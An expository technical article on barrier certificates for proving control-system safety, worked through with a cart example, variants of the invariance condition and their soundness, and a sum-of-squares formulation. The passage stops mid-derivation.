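# Barrier certificates as constraints in controller synthesis

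## What a barrier certificate proves

A barrier certificate is a function of a system's state that proves the system can never enter a given set of unsafe states. The function is at most zero at every possible starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and cannot rise above zero while the system runs. Control engineers use barrier certificates to verify existing controllers and to design new ones. To design a controller, they write the certificate's defining conditions as constraints of an optimisation problem, and a solver searches for a controller together with a certificate that proves it safe. The method applies to both simple hand-written control laws and neural networks trained on data.

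The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as its position and velocity. A *controller* is a rule that maps the state to an action (usually called a policy when it is learned by a machine). The system and its controller together form the *closed loop*, in which the current state alone determines what happens next, apart from disturbances such as wind. A *trajectory*, or run, is the sequence of states the closed loop passes through. Safety is defined relative to an *initial set* of possible starting states and an *unsafe set* of forbidden states. The closed loop is safe if no trajectory from the initial set ever reaches the unsafe set.

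The example throughout is a cart on a straight track. Its position p is measured from the centre of the track, its velocity is v, and a motor pushes it with force u. With unit mass and no friction, p′ = v and v′ = u, where the prime marks a rate of change. Runs start in the disc p² + v² ≤ 0.25, so the cart begins at most half a unit from the centre, with a speed of at most 0.5. The track ends at p = ±1, so every state with |p| ≥ 1 is unsafe. The controller u = −p − v pulls the cart back towards the centre and brakes it.

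### Why simulation is not enough

Simulating the cart from a thousand random starting points can't prove that it never collides, because the initial disc contains infinitely many states and the simulations test only a thousand of them. For this cart, the simulations would still give the right answer.

This matters because dangerous behaviour can be rare. Chen and Sankaranarayanan's *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a system with three continuous variables and four modes of operation. Only 6 of 5,000 random runs entered one of the modes, so a test of 500 runs would miss that mode more often than not. The paper also mentions a more realistic system in which nearly 100 million random simulations failed to expose a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. Violations can be rare in simple systems too. In *Multiple Shooting, CEGAR-based Falsification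 for Hybrid Systems*, Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues simulated the van der Pol oscillator, a textbook model with two variables, from 1,000 random starts, and only one run reached the unsafe set.

The classical alternative is to compute the *reachable set*, which *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) defines as all the states that the system can reach from any initial state under any admissible disturbance. If this set does not touch the unsafe set, the system is safe. For many kinds of system, however, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether a given state is reachable. Tools therefore compute a somewhat larger set that is certain to contain the reachable one. They start from a simple shape around the initial set, such as an ellipsoid or a polytope, compute a shape that encloses every state the system can reach in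 a short time interval, and repeat from there.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that these tools have analyzed linear systems with more than a billion state variables, but nonlinear systems with only tens. Their main limitation is that an analysis covering ten seconds usually doesn't show what happens in the eleventh. The computation can be extended to unlimited time, but Althoff and colleagues note that it often never terminates on systems that switch between modes.

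A barrier certificate can prove that a system is safe without computing its trajectories. It is a function B whose zero level, the set of states where B = 0, separates the initial states from the unsafe ones and cannot be crossed outwards by any trajectory. The region where B ≤ 0 therefore contains every reachable state (Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024, *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates*). This region may be much larger than the set of reachable states, but the proof holds as long as the region contains no unsafe states.

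Someone still has to find B. According to Abate and colleagues, a computer can often check a candidate efficiently, but finding one is much harder. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that calling a function a "certificate" does not guarantee that it is easy to verify. The difficulty of the search depends on the geometry. If the reachable states pass close to the unsafe ones, or form a complicated shape, a simple function may not be able to separate them.

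### The three conditions

The argument is easiest to see for a closed loop that moves in discrete steps. Its *transition relation* is the set of all pairs (x, y) such that the system can go from state x to state y in one step. With disturbances, the same x may have several possible successors. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026), in *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates*, give the standard definition, under which B is a barrier certificate if it meets three *verification conditions*:

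1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the initial set.
2. B(x) > 0 for every x in the unsafe set.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0 and the system can step from x to y, then B(y) ≤ 0.

Safety follows by induction over the steps. Every trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, … starts in the initial set, so B(x₀) ≤ 0 by condition 1. If B(xₖ) ≤ 0, then condition 3 gives B(xₖ₊₁) ≤ 0, because the system can step from xₖ to xₖ₊₁. Hence B is at most zero at every state of the trajectory. B is positive at every unsafe state by condition 2, so the trajectory contains no unsafe states.

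The proof never used the number of steps, or any fact about the trajectory beyond where it started. One function therefore covers all runs, for unlimited time. And although the conclusion is about whole trajectories, each condition concerns only a single state or a single step. Wang and colleagues see the main use of safety certificates in this exchange of a trajectory-level condition for a pointwise one. (They write the certificate with the opposite sign, so that the safe states are those where the function is at least zero. Much of the control literature does the same, and it is worth checking which convention a paper follows.)

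A system with finitely many states shows how the conditions turn into constraints. Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, take four states with the possible steps 1→2, 2→3 and 2→4. Runs start in state 1, and state 4 is unsafe. The unknowns are four numbers, B₁ to B₄, the values of the certificate at the four states. Prajna and Rantzer demand that B does not increase along any step, which is slightly more than condition 3 requires:

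B₂ ≤ B₁, B₃ ≤ B₂, B₄ ≤ B₂.

Subject to these constraints, they maximise B₄ − B₁. If the maximum is positive, a certificate exists, because adding a constant to all four values can make B₁ zero and B₄ positive. Here the constraints give B₄ ≤ B₂ ≤ B₁, so the maximum is zero and there is no certificate. This is correct because the path 1→2→4 leads to the unsafe state. If the last arrow is reversed, so that the step goes from 4 to 2, the constraint becomes B₂ ≤ B₄. B₄ then has no upper bound, and the values 0, 0, 0 and 1 form a certificate.

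Barrier certificates use a proof pattern familiar from computer science. A loop that starts at x = 0 and adds 2 on each pass never produces 7, because x starts even, each pass keeps it even, and 7 is odd. The property "x is even" is an *inductive invariant*, meaning that it holds initially and every step preserves it. Prajna's doctoral thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005), explicitly identifies "B(x) ≤ 0" as an invariant of the closed loop.

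The comparison also explains why a certificate usually has to prove more than the safety property itself. For the cart, that property is |p| < 1. It holds along every run, but satisfying it now does not guarantee satisfying it later, because a cart at p = 0.9 with velocity 2 is on the track but about to leave it. An inductive proof needs a stronger property that also limits the velocity, so B has to depend on v even though the unsafe set does not.

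### Continuous time, and the cart

The cart moves continuously, so there is no next state to compare with. The *Lie derivative* takes its place. This is the rate at which B changes as the state moves. If the closed loop obeys x′ = f(x), where f is the *vector field* that assigns to each state its direction and speed of motion, then the Lie derivative is the gradient of B times f:

∂B/∂x₁ · f₁(x) + … + ∂B/∂xₙ · fₙ(x).

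Conditions 1 and 2 stay as they are. In the simplest version of condition 3, the Lie derivative must be at most zero at every state of the *domain* (the region on which one checks the conditions) and for every value a disturbance may take. B then never increases along a run. Since B is at most zero at the start, it stays at most zero, and the run cannot reach an unsafe state.

The guarantee holds only as long as the run stays in the domain. Prajna builds this into the definition of safety by considering only trajectories that remain there. The proof does not cover a run that leaves the domain and comes back elsewhere, so the size of the domain matters when reading a safety claim. Published definitions also differ over where condition 3 must hold and how strictly, and not all of them imply safety.

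For the cart, take

B = p² + v² − 0.5.

On the initial disc p² + v² is at most 0.25, so B is at most −0.25. On the unsafe set p² is at least 1, so B is at least 0.5 whatever the velocity. For the third condition, the partial derivatives of B are 2p and 2v, and with u = −p − v the vector field is (v, −p − v). The Lie derivative is therefore

2p·v + 2v·(−p − v) = −2v²,

which is never positive. All three conditions hold, on the whole plane, so the domain causes no trouble either. The cart never reaches the end of the track, from any permitted start, at any time. Nobody had to solve the differential equation.

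Any constant from 0.25 up to, but not including, 1 would pass the same three checks as 0.5. Using 0.25 gives a stronger conclusion, because the region B ≤ 0 is then the initial disc itself and the cart stays within half a unit of the centre. A safe system typically has many certificates, which makes it easier to find one.

A barrier certificate for one model may fail for another. Suppose a computer simulates the same cart in steps of length h, so that the next state is p + hv, v + h(−p − v). Starting from p = √0.5, v = 0, B rises from zero to 0.5h² in one step, so B is not a certificate for the stepped cart. The stepped cart may well be safe, but it needs a different proof.

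The function p² + v² is also a *Lyapunov function* for this cart. Lyapunov functions are the standard tool for proving stability. Such a function has its minimum at the resting point and never increases along trajectories, and if it keeps falling, the system must settle there. Barrier certificates are based on the same idea of studying how one number changes along the motion without solving for the motion itself, but they prove safety rather than stability. Without braking, so that u = −p, the Lie derivative of B is zero everywhere and the cart swings back and forth forever. B is still a valid certificate because swinging within the disc is safe, even though the cart never settles. If the motor instead pushes in the direction of travel, with u = −p + v, the Lie derivative is 2v² and the check correctly fails, because the cart swings wider and wider until it runs off the track, unless it starts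 at rest in the exact centre.

### Where the method comes from

The idea behind barrier certificates goes back to a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Under this theorem, a system cannot leave a set if and only if, at every point on the set's boundary, the motion runs along the boundary or points inwards. Stephen Prajna used barrier certificates in 2003 for model validation, to show that a nonlinear model cannot account for observed data. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, turned them into a method for proving the safety of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes, as a thermostat does.

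Prajna and Jadbabaie's first example shows what barrier certificates can add to reachable-set computation. The system has two variables and one uncertain parameter, and its initial disc contains a saddle point, an equilibrium near which a run can stay arbitrarily long before drifting away. No computation over a finite time horizon can settle such a case exactly, but they found a polynomial certificate of degree 4 that proves safety over the whole range of the parameter.

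*A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), a journal version written with George Pappas, also covers systems with random behaviour. For these systems, a certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set. Prajna's thesis mentions that the method had already been applied successfully to a NASA life support system with six modes and ten continuous variables.

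### From checking a controller to designing one

So far, the controller has been fixed in advance. When it still has to be designed, condition 3 changes. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) requires that every state where B ≤ 0 have an available input that keeps B ≤ 0 at the next step. A controller that picks such an input at each state is then safe. *BarrierBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on finding certificates, poses the design problem the same way.

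Whether a controller can satisfy the condition with a given B depends on which inputs are available. If the cart's motor can push with a strength of at most 0.5 in either direction, no controller can satisfy it with B = p² + v² − 0.5. At p = 0.7 and v = 0.1, B is zero and its rate of change is 2v(p + u). Even with the strongest permitted push, u = −0.5, this rate is 0.04, so B rises above zero whatever the motor does. Lowering the constant from 0.5 to 0.25 solves the problem. On the smaller disc |p| is at most 0.5, so the motor can always apply u = −p, which holds B constant.

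The limits of the motor rule out some certificates, and a poorly chosen certificate can rule out every controller, including safe ones. It therefore makes sense to search for the controller and the certificate together. The designer fixes a family of controllers, for instance u = −k₁p − k₂v with unknown gains k₁ and k₂, and a *template* for the certificate, for instance all polynomials of degree 2 in p and v with unknown coefficients. The designer also chooses a measure of performance, such as how quickly the cart returns to the centre or how little effort the motor uses. The optimisation problem is then to find the gains and coefficients that maximise performance while satisfying the three conditions at every state.

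The four-state system needed three constraints, one for each possible step. Because the conditions must hold at every state, the cart needs infinitely many constraints on the same few unknowns, and no solver can take an infinite list as input. For polynomial systems, sums of squares can replace that list with a finite condition on matrices. Neural networks are usually trained on a finite sample of states, and a separate verifier checks the rest.

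## Choosing conditions that do imply safety

The conditions on the initial and unsafe sets are much the same throughout the literature. The third condition, which is meant to keep B from rising above zero during a run, has at least half a dozen versions, and the one in the paper that introduced barrier certificates for hybrid systems does not imply safety. Anyone who searches for B, or reads a claim based on such a search, needs to know which version was used.

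The versions also differ in how many functions they accept, and in whether those functions form a *convex* set, meaning that every weighted average of two certificates is also a certificate. Solvers can search a convex set efficiently and reliably, but in a non-convex set they may return a poor solution when a better one exists. The conditions on the initial and unsafe sets are always convex, so convexity depends only on the third condition.

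### At most zero on the whole domain

The simplest condition, which the cart satisfied, requires the Lie derivative to be at most zero at every state of the domain, so B never increases along a run. The functions that satisfy it form a convex set because the Lie derivative of an average is the average of the Lie derivatives.

The drawback is that B must not increase anywhere, even at states that no run visits. Take the one-variable system x′ = 1 − 8x² on the domain [−2, 2], with initial set [−2, −1] and unsafe set [1, 2]. Every run from the initial set moves left, away from the unsafe set. The function B = x − ½ separates the two sets, and the motion at its zero, x = ½, also points left. But for x between about −0.35 and 0.35 the motion points right, so B increases there and the condition fails. No polynomial of degree 1 or 2 satisfies the condition. The cubic (8/3)x³ − x satisfies it, since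 its Lie derivative is −(8x² − 1)². This version can therefore require a more complicated template than the problem seems to need.

### Only where B is zero

Theorem 1 of Prajna and Jadbabaie is false. It requires a Lie derivative of at most zero only at states where B = 0. This seems sufficient because a run can't get from B ≤ 0 to B > 0 without passing through B = 0.

The system x′ = 1, with the same domain [−2, 2], initial set [−2, −1] and unsafe set [1, 2], satisfies all the printed conditions with B = x³ but is unsafe. B is negative on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set, and its Lie derivative, 3x², is zero at x = 0, the only state where B = 0. The run that starts at −1 is at −1 + t after time t, so it reaches the unsafe state 1 at time 2. Along this run B = (t − 1)³, which crosses zero at t = 1 with slope zero. The step that fails in the published proof is the claim, made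 without justification, that B cannot become positive.

The flaw arises because the gradient of B vanishes at x = 0. Ghorbal, Sogokon and Platzer point out in *A Hierarchy of Proof Rules for Checking Positive Invariance* that the Lie derivative at such a state is zero along any vector field, so it gives no information about the motion. The same problem occurs with the cube of any differentiable function B that is negative on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. The cube has the same signs as B, and its gradient, 3B² times the gradient of B, vanishes wherever B = 0. It therefore satisfies the printed condition for every system, safe or not. A solver working with a cubic template could return a "proof" of safety for an unsafe system.

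Prajna's 2005 thesis repairs the condition by requiring the Lie derivative to be *strictly negative* where B = 0, and an appendix gives the x³ example on the whole real line. *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems* (Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues) notes that the 2004 version is unsound in degenerate cases and names a later article that reproduced it, so readers may still come across it. Work on neural certificates commonly uses the strict version. Examples are *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) and *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026).

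To prove the strict version, suppose a run starts with B ≤ 0 and has B > 0 at some later time T. Let s be the last time before T at which B = 0. B is positive between s and T, so its rate of change at s cannot be negative. This contradicts the strict condition, which requires that rate to be negative. The function x³ fails the strict condition because its Lie derivative at x = 0 is zero.

For x′ = 1 − 8x², the function B = x − ½ satisfies the strict version because its Lie derivative is −1 at its zero, x = ½. The function x + ½ also satisfies it, with a Lie derivative of −1 at x = −½. Their average, x, does not, because its Lie derivative is +1 at its zero, x = 0. The set of certificates that satisfy the strict version is therefore not convex.

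More functions usually satisfy the strict version than the whole-domain version, but some satisfy only the whole-domain version. For example, the cart's certificate B = p² + v² − 0.5 is valid but fails the strict version, because its Lie derivative, −2v², is zero at the two points of the circle B = 0 where v = 0.

A second repair in Prajna's appendix covers such cases. The inequality may stay non-strict if the gradient of B is nonzero wherever B = 0, the domain is an open set, there is no disturbance, and the vector field is *locally Lipschitz*. Locally Lipschitz means that, near any given state, the field's values at two states differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states. This guarantees that each starting state has only one run. The cart meets all these requirements.

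Prajna also shows why the Lipschitz requirement is needed. Let x′ = x^(1/3), start at x = 0, and let every state x ≥ 1 be unsafe. With B = x, the gradient is 1 everywhere and the Lie derivative is zero at x = 0. One solution stays at 0 forever, but x(t) = (2t/3)^(3/2) also solves the equation from the same start and reaches the unsafe set at t = 1.5.

### The exponential form

A third version requires the Lie derivative of B to be at most λB at every state of the domain, for a number λ that the designer fixes in advance. Dai, Gan and colleagues credit it to Kong and colleagues in *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013). This condition implies safety because, along a run, the product e^(−λt)·B has rate of change e^(−λt)·(B′ − λB), which is at most zero. Since the product starts at or below zero and the exponential factor is positive, B stays at or below zero.

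This version also rules out x³. The condition would require 3x² ≤ λx³ on the whole domain. For nonzero x this means 3 ≤ λx, which fails near zero for every λ. With λ = 0, the exponential form becomes the whole-domain version, which x³ violates everywhere except x = 0.

If λ is negative, B may rise where it is negative, but only at a rate that shrinks to zero as B approaches zero, and it must fall where it is positive. If λ is positive, B must fall where it is negative and may rise where it is positive. For x′ = 1 − 8x², the linear function x − ½ satisfies the condition with λ = −4, because 1 − 8x² ≤ −4(x − ½) is equivalent to 8x² − 4x + 1 ≥ 0, which holds for every x. The function x + ½ fails with λ = −4 but satisfies the condition with λ = 4.

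For any fixed λ, both sides of the inequality are linear in B, so the certificates form a convex set and a solver can search for one directly. This is the main attraction of this version, which here accepts a linear certificate, as the strict version does. If λ is also unknown, the product λB contains two unknowns and the problem is no longer convex, so in practice one tries several values of λ. Sogokon and colleagues note that earlier experiments found that the sign of λ significantly affects which certificates a solver can find.

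*Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares* (2018) compares the whole-domain condition with one that lets the certificate change in the unfavourable direction inside the safe set. On a simple example, the second condition certifies a significantly larger region as safe.

The bound on B′ can also be nonlinear in B. Dai and colleagues allow B′ ≤ ω(B) for a function ω of one variable, such as ω(b) = −b + b². Safety can then be checked on the single-variable system b′ = ω(b). If b starts at or below zero and stays there, so does B, because the solution b bounds B from above. This is the *comparison principle*, a standard tool for differential equations. Sogokon and colleagues show that the whole-domain and exponential versions are special cases of it, with ω(b) = 0 and ω(b) = λb. For nonlinear ω, the functions B that satisfy the condition generally do not form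 a convex set.

Panja and Platzer (2026), in *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, stress that ω must be locally Lipschitz. The x³ example fails this condition. There B′ = 3x² = 3B^(2/3), so ω(b) = 3b^(2/3), which has infinite slope at b = 0. The solution b = (t − 1)³ can therefore cross zero even though ω(0) = 0. The run of x′ = x^(1/3) escapes in the same way, with ω(b) = b^(1/3).

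Panja and Platzer also prove that *control barrier functions* are a special case of their comparison condition. Engineers use these functions to build controllers that enforce safety, but traditionally without verifying the functions first. *Characterizing Safety* (2020) points out that imposing a condition of this kind on the whole domain also removes the need for extra regularity assumptions on the barrier function, so nobody has to check separately where the gradient vanishes.

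Sogokon and colleagues extend the idea to several functions at once. Suppose x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = x₁, both variables start at or below zero, and every state with x₁ > 0 is unsafe. The system is safe because neither variable can increase while both are nonpositive. But no single polynomial B satisfies the whole-domain or the exponential version. B would have to be zero wherever x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, because these initial states border the unsafe set. A polynomial that is zero on half of a line is zero on the whole line, so B would also be zero at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, and the run from that state immediately enters the unsafe set.

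The pair B₁ = x₁, B₂ = x₂ does prove safety. The condition becomes B₁′ ≤ B₂ and B₂′ ≤ B₁. In general, the condition bounds each Bᵢ′ above by a fixed linear combination of all the functions, in which the weights on the functions other than Bᵢ are nonnegative.

### Discrete time and looking several steps ahead

When the system moves in discrete steps, checking only the states where B = 0 does not guarantee safety, because a step can take B from negative to positive without landing on zero. The condition from the previous section, that B(next) ≤ 0 whenever B ≤ 0, avoids this problem. It is the most permissive one-step condition, since it holds exactly when the region B ≤ 0 is invariant. But the certificates that satisfy it need not form a convex set. For example, if the state −¼ steps to ¼ and every other state stays where it is, then x − ½ and x + ½ both satisfy the condition, but their average,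 x, does not.

The stronger requirement that B(next) ≤ γB at every state, for a fixed γ ≥ 0, restores convexity. After k steps, B is at most γᵏ times its initial value, which is at most zero, so B stays at most zero. Setting γ = 1 gives B(next) ≤ B, the counterpart of the whole-domain version. With γ = 0, B must be at most zero after every step, even from a state where it was positive. A negative γ would be unsound because, with γ = −1 for example, B could go from −1 to +1 in one step.

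The stepped cart showed that one step of lookahead can be too little: its B can rise slightly above zero in one step, although the cart is about to be pulled back. *k-inductive* certificates allow such temporary rises. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use a number of steps k and a tolerance ε > 0, with these conditions:

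1. B ≤ 0 on the initial set.
2. B > (k − 1)ε on the unsafe set.
3. One step raises B by at most ε, from any state where B ≤ (k − 1)ε.
4. After k steps B is no higher than before, from any state where B ≤ 0.

Condition 4 implies that B is at most zero at steps 0, k, 2k and so on. B can rise at most k − 1 times between consecutive steps in this sequence, by at most ε each time, so it never exceeds (k − 1)ε. Every unsafe state has a higher value, so the system never reaches one. When k = 1, the conditions reduce to those of an ordinary certificate.

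When h = 0.1, setting k = 10 and ε = 0.01 is enough for the old function to prove the stepped cart safe. One step multiplies p² + v² by at most 1.011, so it rises by less than 0.01 in the relevant region. Ten steps multiply it by at most 0.95. B is at least 0.5 on the unsafe set, well above the 0.09 that condition 2 requires.

Looking ahead does not make more systems provable in principle. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) states that, in discrete time, an ordinary certificate exists exactly when the system is safe. If the system is safe, setting B to −1 at every reachable state and to 1 everywhere else gives such a certificate. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) gives the same equivalence for k-inductive certificates. Looking ahead helps because a simple function may pass the k-step test when only a complicated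 one would pass the one-step test.

The drawback is that condition 4 contains the system's map applied k times. If the map is a polynomial of degree 2, ten applications can give degree 1,024. The degree doesn't grow for the cart because its map is linear. The accepted functions form a convex set if k and ε are fixed and conditions 3 and 4 apply to all states. Wooding and colleagues note that sum-of-squares methods often apply them to all states to simplify computation.

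*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) combines lookahead with using several functions in place of one, and describes the advantages of the two techniques as incomparable. For continuous time, *t-Barrier Certificates* (2018) checks a candidate by computing reachable sets from the barrier for a limited time, but the result holds for unlimited time.

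### Runs that leave the domain

Even a sound third condition guarantees nothing about a run after the run leaves the domain. For x′ = 1 − 8x², every run from the initial set leaves the domain almost at once by passing −2. These runs don't go on to reach an unsafe state, but runs of other systems can.

Suppose the cart's motor applies u = −p, so the cart oscillates without damping, and someone checks the conditions only on the domain v ≤ 0, where the cart is moving left or standing still. The cart starts at rest at p = −0.5, and the states with p ≥ 0.5 are unsafe. The function B = p meets all three conditions, because it is negative at the start and positive on the unsafe set, and its Lie derivative, v, is at most zero throughout the domain. But the cart immediately starts moving right and leaves the domain. At time π it comes to rest at p = 0.5, which is back in the domain and unsafe. The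 system is still safe under Prajna's definition.

One can close the gap by also requiring B to be positive on the boundary of the domain. A run cannot leave the domain without touching the boundary, and it cannot touch the boundary while B ≤ 0. The cart's original certificate meets this requirement on any domain that contains the disc p² + v² ≤ 0.5 in its interior.

Another way is to treat a layer of states just inside the domain's boundary as unsafe. Zhao and colleagues do this for a car that has to follow a straight line. Their domain extends to a distance of 6 from the line, and every state beyond 5 is unsafe. They restrict the heading angle in the same way, so the unsafe set forms a closed shell around the permitted states. In continuous time, this shell can be thin.

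In discrete time the shell must be wider than the longest possible step, or the system could jump over it. Many discrete-time definitions, including that of Wooding and colleagues, avoid the issue by assuming that every step that starts in the domain also ends in it. The theorem is then correct, but someone has to check the assumption for the real system.

### Disturbances and changes of mode

If the third condition holds for every permitted value of a bounded disturbance, the same proofs work however quickly the disturbance changes. If the disturbance changes slowly or is an unknown constant, this requirement is stricter than necessary. In these cases, Prajna lets B also depend on the disturbance d and adds the term ∂B/∂d · d′ to the Lie derivative. This term is zero for an unknown constant.

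The choice of condition matters when the system is subject to disturbances. Suppose a gust of wind w, at most 0.3 in either direction, acts on the cart, so that v′ = −p − v + w. The Lie derivative of the old certificate, p² + v² − 0.5, becomes −2v² + 2vw. This is positive whenever the cart drifts slowly downwind, so the certificate fails.

In fact no polynomial can satisfy the whole-domain version here, however weak the wind. Near the centre, suitable gusts can carry the cart from any state to any other and back again. B may not rise on either trip, so it must be constant in that region, and a polynomial that is constant on a region is constant everywhere. The exponential form has no such difficulty. With λ = −¼ it accepts

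B = 3p² + 2pv + 2v² − 2

on the whole plane, because B may now rise near the centre, where it is far below zero.

Systems that switch between modes need one function per mode. Each function has to satisfy the three conditions only on the states that its mode allows. If the system can jump from state x in mode i to state y in mode j, then Bᵢ(x) ≤ 0 must also imply Bⱼ(y) ≤ 0. As in discrete time, replacing this implication with the stronger inequality Bⱼ(y) ≤ γBᵢ(x), for a fixed γ ≥ 0, makes the set of certificates convex if the conditions within each mode are also convex.

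Switching between two modes can be unsafe even if each mode is safe on its own. For example, the undamped cart could have a strong mode, u = −p, and a weak mode, u = −p/2. The function B₁ = p² + v² − 0.5 proves the strong mode safe, and B₂ = p² + 2v² − 0.5 proves the weak mode safe. A cart that starts in the weak mode at the centre with speed 0.5 swings out to p = √0.5. If it switches to the strong mode there, it returns to the centre with speed √0.5. Switching back to the weak mode at that point takes it to the end of the track.

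This violates the condition on switches, because at the centre with speed √0.5, B₁ is zero but B₂ is 0.5. If the controller may switch from strong to weak only when the cart is at rest, v is zero at the switch, so B₁ and B₂ are equal. Switches from weak to strong are harmless anywhere, since B₁ is never larger than B₂. With this restriction, the pair is a valid certificate for the switching cart.

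Prajna gives results for a system with three state variables and both complications: a disturbance and a controller that switches on and off. The goal was to prove that the first variable stays within ±5 as long as the disturbance stays within ±1. Starting with the whole-domain version in each mode, Prajna could prove this only for disturbances within ±0.005. Prajna then kept B and relaxed the condition by a term λB, as in the exponential form but with λ depending on the state and the disturbance. This raised the limit to 0.625. Recomputing B with the new λ raised it to 1, which completed the proof.

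## Turning the conditions into a sum-of-squares problem

Once the designer has fixed the controller, only the certificate is unknown. For the cart, the template

B = ap² + bpv + qv² − c

reduces the search to four numbers. Terms in p or v alone would not help, because the cart and its track are symmetric. If B(p, v) is a certificate, so is B(−p, −v), and those terms cancel in the average of the two.

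Every state gives a linear inequality in the four numbers. For example, the unsafe state p = 1, v = 0 requires a − c > 0. The problem is difficult because there are infinitely many states.

For polynomial systems, Pablo Parrilo's doctoral thesis of 2000 offered an alternative to enforcing an inequality state by state. The solver searches for an algebraic identity that shows the inequality holds at every state.

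### Sums of squares and Gram matrices

A polynomial is a *sum of squares* (SOS) if it equals f₁² + … + fₘ² for some polynomials f₁, …, fₘ. Such a polynomial can't be negative anywhere. For instance, p² − 2pv + 2v² is never negative because it equals (p − v)² + v².

A computer finds the squares by looking for a matrix. Papachristodoulou and Prajna (2005), in *A Tutorial on Sum of Squares Techniques for Systems Analysis*, take an example from Parrilo's thesis:

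f = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴.

List the monomials z = (x², y², xy) and write f as zᵀQz, which means the sum of Qᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over all pairs i, j, with a symmetric matrix Q. This Q is a *Gram matrix* of f. Comparing coefficients on both sides gives

Q₁₁ = 2, Q₂₂ = 5, Q₁₃ = 1, Q₂₃ = 0, 2Q₁₂ + Q₃₃ = −1.

The last equation leaves some freedom, because x²y² is both the product of x² and y² and the square of xy. The polynomial f is a sum of squares exactly when some choice makes Q *positive semidefinite*, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. Q₁₂ = 1 and Q₃₃ = −3 won't do, since a positive semidefinite matrix has no negative number on its diagonal. Q₁₂ = −3 and Q₃₃ = 5 will, and factoring that matrix gives

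f = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)².

Finding a positive semidefinite matrix whose entries satisfy given linear equations is a *semidefinite program* (SDP). It is convex, and efficient solvers exist. If f has unknown coefficients, they enter the same equations linearly, so the problem is still an SDP. A solver can therefore choose the coefficients of B and the Gram matrices together.

The method can miss polynomials that are nonnegative but not sums of squares. The best-known example is Motzkin's polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. It is never negative, because x²y² is the geometric mean of the other three terms and so can't exceed their average. If it were a sum of squares, the polynomials being squared could contain only the monomials 1, xy, x²y and xy², as comparing coefficients shows. The coefficient of x²y² would then be a sum of squared real numbers, but it is −3.

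In exchange, the time for the SOS test grows only polynomially with the number of variables if the degree is fixed. Papachristodoulou and Prajna note that deciding nonnegativity itself is NP-hard for polynomials of degree 4 or more, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on all cases.

### One multiplier for each set

The conditions on B apply only on particular sets, whereas a sum of squares is nonnegative everywhere. *Multipliers* bridge the difference. Suppose that polynomial inequalities describe the sets: g₀ ≥ 0 on the initial set, gᵤ ≥ 0 on the unsafe set and g_D ≥ 0 on the domain. For the cart, g₀ = 0.25 − p² − v² and gᵤ = p² − 1. Without modes or disturbances, the constraints of Prajna and Jadbabaie amount to finding B and three multipliers σ₀, σᵤ and σ_D, themselves sums of squares, such that the following are sums of squares:

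1. −B − σ₀g₀
2. B − ε − σᵤgᵤ
3. −LB − σ_D g_D

Here LB is the Lie derivative of B, and ε is a small positive number. On the initial set, both σ₀ and g₀ are nonnegative, so the first constraint gives −B ≥ σ₀g₀ ≥ 0, as required. Outside the initial set, g₀ is negative and the term −σ₀g₀ adds a positive amount, so B can be positive. The other two multipliers work the same way.

We need ε because B must be strictly positive on the unsafe set, and a sum of squares can be zero. Without ε, B = 0 would satisfy all three constraints with zero multipliers for every system, safe or not. In exact arithmetic, the size of ε doesn't matter, because multiplying B, ε and the multipliers by the same positive number preserves the constraints. With a numerical solver, ε must be well above the rounding error.

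If several inequalities describe a set, each inequality gets its own multiplier. Prajna and Jadbabaie describe a box by one quadratic inequality per coordinate, (x − l)(h − x) ≥ 0 for an interval from l to h. If the unsafe set has several parts, constraint 2 applies to each part. For a discrete-time system, B(x) − B(next) replaces −LB.

All the unknowns enter linearly, since each multiplier is multiplied only by a known polynomial. The exponential form is also linear in the unknowns if λ is a fixed number, with λB − LB − σ_D g_D as the third expression.

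To require a decrease only near the zero level of B, one can replace λ with an unknown polynomial λ(x). The problem is then non-convex, as it is with an unknown number λ or unknown controller gains. This SOS version is sound even though the theorem it was meant to implement, Prajna and Jadbabaie's Theorem 1, is not. Its constraint implies B′ ≤ λ(x)B throughout the domain, so B can't become positive, by the argument for the exponential form.

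### A cart with a weaker pull

The old certificate, p² + v² − 0.5, fails if the cart's controller is changed to u = −0.2p − v, which brakes as before but pulls towards the centre with a fifth of the force. The certificate's Lie derivative is then 1.6pv − 2v², which is positive at p = 0.5 and v = 0.1, where it equals 0.06.

Changing the weights on p² and v² doesn't help. For B = ap² + qv² − c, the Lie derivative is

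(2a − 0.4q)pv − 2qv².

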